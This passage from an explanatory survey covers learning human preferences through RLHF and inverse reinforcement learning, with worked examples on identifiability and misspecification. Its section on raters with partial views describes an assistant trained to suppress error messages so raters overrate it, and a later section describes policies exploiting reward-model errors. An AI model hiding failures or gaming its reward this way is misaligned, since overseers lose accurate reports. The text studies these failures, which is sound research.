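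The three raters who like A best could change this result by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B would then drop to 4 wins and C would rise to 5, so A would come first with 6. This incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same weakness.

Pooling can also hide how much a question matters to a minority. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of students and raises it by 10 for the other 20 per cent. Including it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but answers that include it lose 80 per cent of their comparisons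 with answers that don't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

The learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, except for some unusual distributions. This condition fails here because students disagree much more about the value of grant information than about most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Comparisons also can't put the students' utilities on one scale, just as they can't for Ann and Ben.

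Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and half by which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. The model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response above a safe one for 3.7 per cent of the prompts, while the model trained on both halves did so for 25.1 per cent. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response.

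Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores, which is wide when some raters would like the response and others would hate it. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of the distribution cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4 per cent in the best version. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 for the ordinary model. The researchers tested only the reward models' judgements and did not train a chatbot on them.

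### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also agree on what they want but not know what the system did. In an early case from 2017, a simulated robot hand appeared to the raters to be grasping an object when it wasn't. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a software assistant that has to install a package and can suppress error messages. The rater sees only the log. She judges it by the total reward G that she expects, given what she thinks may have happened:

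P(log 1 beats log 2) = logistic(E[G | log 1] − E[G | log 2])

Suppose she values a failed installation with a visible error at −5, a hidden failure at −6 because it is harder to fix, and no attempt at 0. When she sees a log that doesn't mention the package, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant didn't try. She therefore values this log at −0.6, compared with −5 for a log with an error message. RLHF will train the assistant to suppress errors, as it would whenever she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 5/6.

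Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better to the rater than a truly optimal one, and she overestimates it by more than she overestimates the optimal one. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the assistant makes the result worse for the rater to stop her from underestimating it. For example, it might fill the log with details she would rather not read, because she would otherwise assume it had skipped the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to the rater, then at least one of these failures occurs. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that each state always produces the same observation. The result also applies to DPO.

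A learner given the rater's beliefs can correct for some of this. In four small tests with a simulated rater, standard RLHF chose the wrong action every time, while a learner given the rater's beliefs chose the right one in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. But some feedback lacks the information the learner needs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's choices can't show whether she minds the suppression.

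Sometimes the learner has only a partial view. A chatbot can observe a user's words and clicks, but not the goals and beliefs behind them. Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that estimates such hidden states with an imperfect model and then infers rewards from comparisons. They split the error in the rewards into three parts: one that shrinks with more comparisons, one from the imperfect model, and one from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. If the model is fixed, more comparisons do not reduce the second part. Their guarantee also requires the influence of past hidden states to fade quickly enough, since otherwise each mistaken estimate could make the next one worse.

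### Choosing the next question

Raters' time is expensive, so they should be given the comparisons that reveal the most about their preferences. A common rule is to choose the comparison with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the rater's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the rater's preferences were known.

Suppose a robot thinks its user is equally likely to want her coffee mug kept away from her laptop or close to it. In one comparison of two paths, she would pick the first with probability 0.9 if she wants the mug kept away and 0.1 if she wants it close. Her answer would give the robot about 0.53 bits of information, roughly half of what it needs to determine which she wants. In another comparison, the paths are so alike that she would pick at random in either case. The robot is just as unsure which path she will pick, but it would learn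 nothing about her preference from her choice.

The information-gain rule depends on what the learner already believes, which may be wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that watches a person demonstrate a task before asking her questions. She may have paid attention to a laptop but not to how close a mug came to people. The standard method treats the whole demonstration as evidence, so it draws false conclusions about the features she neglected and wastes its first questions correcting them. The paper's robot uses an existing technique to identify the neglected features. It keeps its estimates for the features she attended to, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. The information-gain rule then selects questions about the neglected features without further instruction.

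In simulations with a robot arm, this method scored 13.0 per cent higher than the standard one after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The researchers then tested it with 12 people, and also tried telling them which feature the robot was unsure about. Both the method and the added information significantly improved the rewards that the robot inferred. However, the robot received a correct list of neglected features in the test with people. In the simulations, it sometimes listed a feature by mistake, so it discarded good information and had to recover it through questions.

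Telling people what to focus on also has drawbacks. Someone who thinks only about the mug's distance from people doesn't reveal how much extra risk to the laptop she would accept to improve that distance. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of these explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant also said she liked balancing the features herself.

### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

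Every reward model contains errors, and these errors matter more the harder the developer optimises against the model. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model correctly gives them all 0, except for one that it gives 3. The starting model produces this response once in 1,000 times. Under the formula for the best policy, its probability rises to only 2 per cent with β = 1, but to over 99 per cent with β = 0.25. A test on the starting model's outputs would probably have missed the error because the response was so rare.

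Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this over-optimisation in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised a policy against a smaller model, that model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores first rose and then fell.

Developers can stop training early or raise β, but either step limits the real improvement too. They can also collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs. Raters who saw the odd response would mark it down, and training on their comparisons would correct the reward model's error. This only works if the raters can see what is wrong. If the new policy suppresses error messages, raters who are shown only the log will prefer its outputs again.

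## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns from what the observed agent does anyway, such as the routes a taxi driver takes, so it doesn't need raters to compare options. It takes a record of states and actions, usually with a description of the environment, and produces a reward function, or a range of them, that would explain the record.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one can watch how a controller acts and recover the cost function it minimises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions for machines in tasks where nobody can write one down.

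Given a long enough record, a learner can estimate an agent's policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Inferring the reward from the policy is harder. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, treat the two steps separately and show that the reward remains ambiguous even when the learner knows the policy perfectly.

### A walker with two exits

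Suppose a man leaves his office each evening by one of two exits. The near exit is one step away and the far exit is three, and he never turns back after setting off. He gets a reward only when he arrives, either R(near) or R(far), and his discount factor is 0.9. The first step is undiscounted, so when he sets off, the near exit is worth R(near) and the far exit is worth 0.9² × R(far) = 0.81 R(far).

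If he is optimal and picks the far exit, the learner can conclude only that 0.81 R(far) is at least R(near). Rewards of 10 for the far exit and 0 for the near one satisfy this, but so do 10 and 8, or 0 and 0. Watching him take the far exit every evening for another year would not narrow the possibilities.

Now suppose he is Boltzmann-rational and takes the far exit nine times in ten. The coefficient, which multiplies the values and so sets how rare his mistakes are, is 1. The logarithm of the odds therefore equals the gap in value:

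0.81 R(far) − R(near) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

His occasional trips to the near exit give us an equation instead of an inequality, but it has two unknowns, the rewards for the two exits. Rewards of 2.71 for the far exit and 0 for the near one satisfy it, up to rounding, and so do 5.18 and 2. IRL methods differ largely in how they choose between such candidates.

### Constraints from optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell started with an agent that always acts optimally and a reward that depends only on the state. Such an agent picks the action that leads, on average, to the most valuable next state. If a\* is the action it takes in state s, then for every other action a,

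sum over s′ of P(s′|s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ sum over s′ of P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here P gives the transition probabilities and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward starting from s′ under the observed policy. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the constraint from the definition of an optimal policy. Since the learner knows the policy, V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards with known weights, so every constraint is linear. Standard linear programming can then find rewards that satisfy them all.

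A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the constraints. To get a more informative answer, the program maximises the margin by which the chosen actions beat the alternatives. Slides from Brown University (2024) add a bound on the rewards, without which the margin could grow without limit, and a penalty of λ times their total size, which favours solutions where most states have no reward.

For the optimal walker, with rewards between −10 and 10, the program maximises

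0.81 R(far) − R(near) − λ(|R(far)| + |R(near)|)

With λ = 0.5, the learner infers a reward of 10 for the far exit and −10 for the near one. With λ = 0.9, the rewards are 0 and −10, so the learner would conclude that he is indifferent to the far exit and avoids the near one. With λ = 1.1, both rewards are 0. His behaviour is the same in all three cases, so what he seems to want depends on the learner's choice of λ.

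In a large environment the program can't list every constraint, so the learner can sample some of them and describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, as the ranking SVM did for web pages. It can also penalize violations rather than forbid them, in case no available reward makes the behaviour optimal.

### Matching the expert's results

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) set a more modest goal. Their learner has to perform as well as an expert, whether or not it finds the expert's reward. One of their examples is motorway driving, where replaying the expert's movements would fail because the traffic is different each time.

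They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ·f(s, a), with unknown weights θ. A policy's feature counts μ are the expected discounted total of each feature, so its expected discounted reward is θ·μ. If the learner's policy has the same feature counts as the expert's, it earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are.

The walker's features could be arrival at the near exit and arrival at the far exit. If he takes the far exit nine times in ten, his feature counts are 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A robot with the same counts would earn the same reward as he does, 0.1 R(near) + 0.729 R(far), without needing to know R(near) or R(far).

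To find such a policy, the learner starts with an arbitrary one and repeats two steps. It looks for reward weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is small, at which point some mixture of its policies nearly matches the expert's feature counts. The weights are a by-product, and Abbeel and Ng say the algorithm is not guaranteed to recover the expert's true reward.

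Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that margin methods assume the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative. Real demonstrations are noisy, and the features always leave out something the expert cared about. For the walker who uses both exits, no rewards make his mixture strictly better than always taking the better exit, so the best possible margin is zero.

### A distribution over reward functions

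Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, allows for noise in the agent's behaviour and produces a probability distribution over reward functions. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function. After each observed action, it raises the probability of reward functions that made the action likely and lowers the others. It assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and takes an action's value to be the expected discounted reward of taking it and then acting optimally. There are usually too many reward functions to list, so the learner draws a random sample of them in proportion to their updated probabilities.

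Suppose the learner considers three pairs of rewards for the walker equally likely. The far exit is worth 2.71 and the near one 0 in the first pair, 5.18 and 2 in the second, and 0 and 2.71 in the third. The learner then sees him take the far exit once. This had a probability of 0.9 under the first two pairs and only 0.06 under the third, so the probability of the third falls from 33 per cent to about 3. Observing him on more evenings will practically eliminate it. But the first two pairs give each exit the same probability every evening, so they will always remain equally likely. If the prior had made the first twice as likely as the second, it would stay twice as likely.

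The earlier methods also favour some reward functions over others, but less explicitly. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method finds the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most states.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues returned to matching feature counts in work published in 2008 and 2010. Many policies can match the same counts, so they chose the most random of these, on the grounds that it assumes the least beyond the data. The 2010 version measures randomness by causal entropy, the expected discounted sum of −ln π(a|s) over a run, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The 2008 version also counted randomness in the environment, which made the modelled agent too risk-seeking.

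If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the most random matching policy follows from a value Q(s, a) for each action and a value V(s) for each state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (sum over s′ of P(s′|s, a) V(s′))

V(s) = ln(sum over a of exp(Q(s, a)))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

This resembles Boltzmann rationality, but the values account for the agent's later randomness. In Bayesian IRL, by contrast, the agent may err now but evaluates each action as if it will act optimally later.

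The learner starts with initial weights, works backwards from later states to earlier ones to find the policy, and then works forwards to predict the feature counts. It raises the weight of any feature whose observed count exceeds the prediction and lowers the others. This procedure also maximises the probability of the observed choices, so it is a maximum-likelihood fit, as in the comparison models.

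Suppose both of the walker's rewards start at 0. The model predicts that he uses each exit half the time, which gives counts of 0.5 for the near exit and 0.405 for the far one. The observed counts are 0.1 and 0.729. If the learner changes each reward by the full difference, the rewards become −0.4 and 0.324, and the predicted share for the far exit rises to 66 per cent. Repeating this leads to rewards of about −1.33 for the near exit and 1.07 for the far one. These rewards also satisfy the equation, and the learner reached them because it started from zero. If it had started from 0 and 2.71, it would have stayed there.

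With more than one junction, maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL make different predictions. Suppose the left turn leads to café A, and the right turn leads to a second junction with cafés B and C. All three offer the same total reward, without discounting. The Bayesian model predicts that a person goes to A half the time and to B and C a quarter of the time each. The maximum-entropy model predicts a third each. Rawat and Rust regard the Bayesian prediction as biased towards paths with fewer branches. But as with the commuter's red and blue buses, the better prediction depends on whether the person sees B and C as different. If they are two doors to the same café, the Bayesian prediction is more plausible.

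Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had kept out of the training data. A 2024 application by Google Maps, the largest published one that Rawat and Rust know of, used 110 million trips and 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### The same model in economics

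Economists had reached almost the same formulas two decades earlier. In 1987 John Rust, who also co-wrote the 2026 comparison, studied how the maintenance manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines. A worn engine is more likely to fail, but a new one is expensive, so each month's decision depends on expectations about later months. Economists call models of such decisions dynamic discrete choice models.

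In Rust's model the decision-maker never makes a mistake. His reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a private shock that he can see and the observer can't. For example, the walker may sometimes have a letter to post by the near exit. His choices therefore look random to the observer. If the shocks are independent from one period to the next and follow the Gumbel distribution, which also leads to the Bradley-Terry model, his choices follow the maximum-entropy formulas exactly.

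The two fields therefore explain the same choices differently, which matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose the rewards are 2.71 for the far exit and 0 for the near one, and an assistant could make the walker use the far exit every evening. His record of exits is the same whether his trips to the near exit are mistakes or reflect private reasons. If they are mistakes, the assistant raises his average value from 1.98 to 2.20. If they reflect private reasons, it lowers his average value from ln 10, or 2.30, to 2.20, because he can no longer act on those reasons.

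Rust's estimation method has two loops. The outer loop tries different reward parameters, and for each trial the inner loop solves the whole decision problem, which is slow when there are many states. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided most of this computation by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and calculating the values from those probabilities.

Economists mainly want to predict what people would do if circumstances changed. Denmark, for instance, has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars, so past behaviour there is little guide to what lower taxes would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing taxes, then simulated the effects of different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most people better off, raise revenue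 and reduce emissions. Such a prediction depends on the inferred rewards being accurate under conditions different from those in which people made their choices.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Two reward functions can produce the same behaviour if they differ by potential shaping. A potential Φ assigns any number to each state, and the shaped reward is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

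Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave −Φ(s₀). Every run from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the agent has no reason to change its choices.

The walker's two candidate reward functions differ in just this way. Suppose the potential is −2 at the start, −2.22 and −2.47 at the two places he passes on the way to the far exit, and 0 at both exits. Shaping then adds 2 for arriving at the near exit, 2.47 for arriving at the far one, and nothing for the steps in between. The reward at the near exit rises from 0 to 2, and the reward at the far exit rises from 2.71 to 5.18.

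Cao and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves. For an agent that follows the maximum-entropy model, one can pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function gives the observed policy together with those values:

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (sum over s′ of P(s′|s, a) v(s′))

The cleaning robot from the first section has 8 states, since it can be in either room and each room can be clean or dirty. With two actions, there are 16 rewards to infer. The policy provides only one independent probability per state, which leaves 8 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

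Setting every v(s) to 0 makes the reward equal to ln π(a|s). The walker then gets −0.11 for setting off towards the far exit, −2.30 for setting off towards the near one, and 0 for arriving at either. These rewards fit his behaviour perfectly, but they imply that he cares about which direction he sets off in and not about where he ends up. Cao and colleagues see separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

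A second ambiguity arises when the reward depends on the next state. Reward can then be moved between the possible results of an action without changing the average, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. The robot's cleaning succeeds nine times in ten, so its average reward is 0.9 whether it gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, or 0 for success and 9 for failure. It would behave identically in both cases, even though the first rewards cleaning and the second rewards failing to clean. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

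Skalse and Abate prove that for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents, potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only ambiguities if the learner knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the amount of noise. Neither affects how the reward function ranks policies in the environment where the learner observed the agent. The agent's behaviour even determines the scale of the rewards, because doubling the walker's rewards would change his odds from 9:1 to 81:1.

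An optimal agent's behaviour reveals less about its rewards than a Boltzmann-rational agent's. The learner can assign any values to the states, then set the rewards so that the agent's chosen actions achieve those values exactly and every other action falls short by any amount. The learner can therefore almost never tell how policies other than the best ones compare. If the office had a third exit that an optimal walker never used, his behaviour wouldn't show whether he liked it more or less than the near one. A Boltzmann-rational walker would reveal this by how often he used each. The learner can identify the best policies, but only if it sees every optimal action, because someone who is indifferent between two exits but always takes the same one looks just like someone who prefers it.

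### Failure in a new environment

The two candidate sets of rewards for the walker predict different behaviour once the building changes. Suppose building work makes the far exit 11 steps away, so that its reward is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With rewards of 2.71 for the far exit and 0 for the near one, the walker would still use the far exit 72 per cent of the time. With 5.18 and 2, he would use it only 45 per cent of the time. When the far exit was three steps away, its extra 2.47 was exactly enough to offset the near exit's extra 2, but at 11 steps it is too little.

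Even a small change can do this. Suppose a better brush raises the robot's success rate from 90 to 95 per cent. One reward function that fits its old behaviour gives −9 for success and 90 for failure, because the average reward is 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 90 = 0.9. With the new brush, this function's average reward for cleaning falls to −4.05, so the robot would do better to leave the room dirty. Under the original rewards, the average rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

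Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment can rank policies very differently in another. They measure this difference on a scale from 0 to 1. If the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, some two reward functions that fit the old behaviour differ by 1, the maximum, in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. These are worst cases, and a learner can do better if it has good reason to rule out some reward functions, such as those that reward failure, but that reason has to come from outside the observed behaviour.

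Economists often supply it by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction, in which stopping has a reward of 0 and the learner measures all other rewards against that. They call the assumption convenient but "far from innocuous". For the walker, assuming that R(near) is 0 gives the far exit a reward of 2.71. If the true rewards are 5.18 for the far exit and 2 for the near one, the inferred rewards fit his old behaviour perfectly, but they predict that he will use the far exit 72 per cent of the time in the altered building, where he actually uses it 45 per cent of the time.

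Another approach, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018 as adversarial IRL, separates the shaping from the rest of the reward. A network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. It scores each step as g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), so h can absorb the shaping, and the learner keeps only g as the reward. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an earlier adversarial method, which only imitates, failed completely, but one trained with the reward from the new method learnt to crawl. Their proof that g is correct up to a constant assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward also depends on the action, changes in h can offset changes in g, so the reward is ambiguous again.

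### Watching the agent in several environments

The altered building that exposes a wrong reward can also help to find the right one. If the walker uses the far exit 45 per cent of the time after the building work, the learner has a second equation:

0.35 R(far) − R(near) = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20

Together with the first equation, this gives about 5.2 for the far exit and 2 for the near one, and no other pair fits both.

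Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for maximum-entropy agents. If the learner observes behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, it can recover the reward up to a constant. The constant can't be determined because adding the same amount to the reward at every step of an endless run doesn't change the agent's choices. The walker example avoids this ambiguity by fixing the reward of every other step at 0.

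Observing a second environment helps only if it differs from the first in the right way. Suppose the building work instead makes both routes one step longer. The near exit is now worth 0.9 R(near) and the far one 0.729 R(far), so the new equation is the old one multiplied by 0.9. The same pairs of rewards still fit, so the learner gains no new information about the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition: identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and a different potential in the second can produce the same new reward function.

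However, a learner can predict behaviour in this longer building without identifying the rewards, because all the candidate reward functions predict that the walker will use the far exit about 88 per cent of the time. Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed that whole classes of economic predictions also don't depend on which reward function the economist picks, while others do.

The theorem also assumes that the reward for taking an action in a given state is the same in both environments. This assumption fails for the cleaning robot if its reward depends on success, because a better brush raises the average reward for cleaning from 0.9 to 0.95. A learner that treated the two averages as equal would attribute any change in behaviour to the wrong cause.

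Sometimes the learner can choose the environments. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, whereas each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to use. Their learner first goes through all the available ones to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each further demonstration in the environment where it should most reduce uncertainty about the parts of the reward that would affect behaviour. An environment is uninformative about some part of the reward if changing that part wouldn't change the expert's policy there.

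The error is how much the learner would lose, according to the true reward, in the environment where its inferred reward performs worst. After the first phase, the bound on this loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are available. Environments outside the available set have an additional error that more demonstrations do not reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal.

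In tests with 100 small mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The full method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

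In a separate test with randomly generated environments, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and then tried it in 1,000 new environments. When the training environments differed unevenly, the worst-case loss was 0.13 for the version without the first phase and 0.20 for the method that took the environments in turn. When they all differed from one another by about the same amount, careful selection made little difference. IRL from a single environment had a loss of 0.24, worse than the 0.20 for copying the expert's actions from a single environment without inferring a reward.

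All the experts in these tests were simulated and followed the maximum-entropy model, with a noise level the learner knew. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who depart from the model, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour the learner assumes. With a real person, the learner would have to estimate that shortfall too.

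## When the agent's rationality is unknown

Measuring how far a person falls short of her own best behaviour requires knowing her preferences, which are what the learner is meant to infer. If the walker takes the near exit one evening in ten, he may be making a mistake, following a habit or posting a letter. The methods described so far choose between such explanations by assuming a behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, concluded that when the person's degree of rationality is unknown, behaviour alone rules out no preferences, even if the learner can predict that behaviour perfectly.

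### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and bias, such as how far ahead she thinks and what she overlooks. Her policy is π = p(R). The learner knows π and must infer p and R.

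For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, because p can be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. Watching the walker in a second building, which helped to pin down his rewards in the previous section, doesn't help here. The policy can include his behaviour in both buildings, and a planner that always returns this larger policy still fits every reward function.

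Suppose the walker takes the far exit every evening. The sensible explanation is that he is rational and likes the far exit better. Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate explanations that fit equally well:

- He wants nothing, so every reward is 0, and his planner sends him to the far exit regardless.
- Each step he takes has a reward of 1 and any other step would have 0. His planner is greedy, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. He therefore enjoys every step for its own sake and doesn't care where he ends up.
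- Each step he takes has a reward of −1 and any other would have 0. His planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so he does what he dislikes most.

If the sensible explanation (p, R) fits the behaviour, its reverse (−p, −R) also fits, where −p is the planner that flips the sign of its reward function and then does what p would do. Under this reversed explanation, the walker dislikes the far exit but always plans a route to it.

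An assistant that doesn't know which explanation is right may do a lot of harm. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is at least half the largest possible regret. This is because, for any reward function R, the policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst totals achievable under R, so one of them must be at least half the gap.

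If the assistant always sends the walker to the far exit, the worst case is a reward of −1 there and 1 at the near exit. He then gets −0.81 instead of 1, a regret of 1.81. Always choosing the near exit has the same worst-case regret, with the rewards swapped. Tossing a coin halves the worst-case regret to 0.905, and the theorem shows that nothing can reduce it further.

### Occam's razor

Countless theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No data could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but the choice between them doesn't matter in practice because both make the same predictions. The choice between theories of human preferences does matter if a machine is going to act on them.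 In a commenter's example, one AI concludes that a person drinks coffee by mistake and would rather not, while another concludes that people want heroin and fail to try it by mistake. With suitable models of human irrationality, both AIs can predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Given the shortest program for any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, a few extra lines that apply the planner p to the reward function R produce the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to all others. If the extra lines take c bits in total, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is also within c bits of (p, R), since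 it needs only two changes of sign.

The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is much longer than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. A sensible planner has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to specify the size of such effects for every product and person.

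They also argue that deciding what counts as a bias requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. People disagree about the rational answer in the Allais paradox, a choice between lotteries in which many people violate the independence axiom. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions affects how people judge their own values.

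A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. If the sensible pair is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable, and no observation can change this ratio because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

The argument depends on the programming language. In a language that encodes the sensible pair as the single symbol 0, the sensible pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be small, but what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. Even a small c can matter. If the two changes of sign add 20 bits, the reversed pair is about a million times less probable than the sensible one, so simplicity may favour the right sign. The learner could still prefer degenerate pairs that are shorter than the sensible one, so the argument depends mostly on the conjecture.

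A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that the draft assumed this complexity without justifying it and set no upper limit on the constant. The reviewer found the reply on the first point convincing, but thought the regret bound added little to Everitt's theorem and that the result about simplicity was the real contribution.

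Other measures of simplicity seem to work no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the planner that ignores rewards among the simplest explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but the learner could then use one of these pairs for half the states and another for the rest.

### When the assumed model is wrong

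In practice a learner avoids this problem by assuming a behavioural model, which will be wrong to some degree. Suppose the walker takes the far exit nine times in ten and his reward at the near exit is 0, but his discount factor is 0.5. The far exit is then worth 0.25 R(far) when he sets off, and this must equal ln 9, so R(far) is 8.79. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that R(far) is 2.71. It ranks the exits correctly but underestimates how much he likes the far one. If a new lift reached the far exit in one step, and a café one step away offered a reward of 5, the learner would send him to the café, although he would prefer the far exit.

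The learner can also get the ranking wrong when both exits have rewards. If R(near) is 2, the true R(far) is 16.79, but the learner infers 5.18. If someone later tells it the right discount factor and it keeps the inferred rewards, it values the far exit at 0.25 × 5.18, or 1.30, and sends him to the near exit, which he usually avoids.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate given unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

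The model of a perfectly optimal agent tolerates no errors under either standard. The Boltzmann model does much better under the weaker standard. A learner using it finds the best policies as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. For example, the walker might choose the better exit nine times in ten out of habit, however much better it is. The learner would identify the right exit but might badly misjudge how much better it is. With a third exit, the learner could also misjudge which of the other two he prefers.

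Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models tolerate only a wrong noise level, which just rescales the rewards. Confusing the two models can even lead a learner to misidentify the best option. Suppose café A in the earlier example has a total reward of 0.3, and cafés B and C, which are both reached by turning right, each have 0. A person who follows the maximum-entropy model turns right about 60 per cent of the time because there are two cafés that way. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that B and C are each better than A by 0.39.

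None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, except in some cases where the learner knows something about the form of the reward. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, as when R(near) is 0, a wrong discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

In these results, an inferred reward function is either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier. They proved that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, some reward functions lead to an error of at least 0.5. The discount-factor result requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next.

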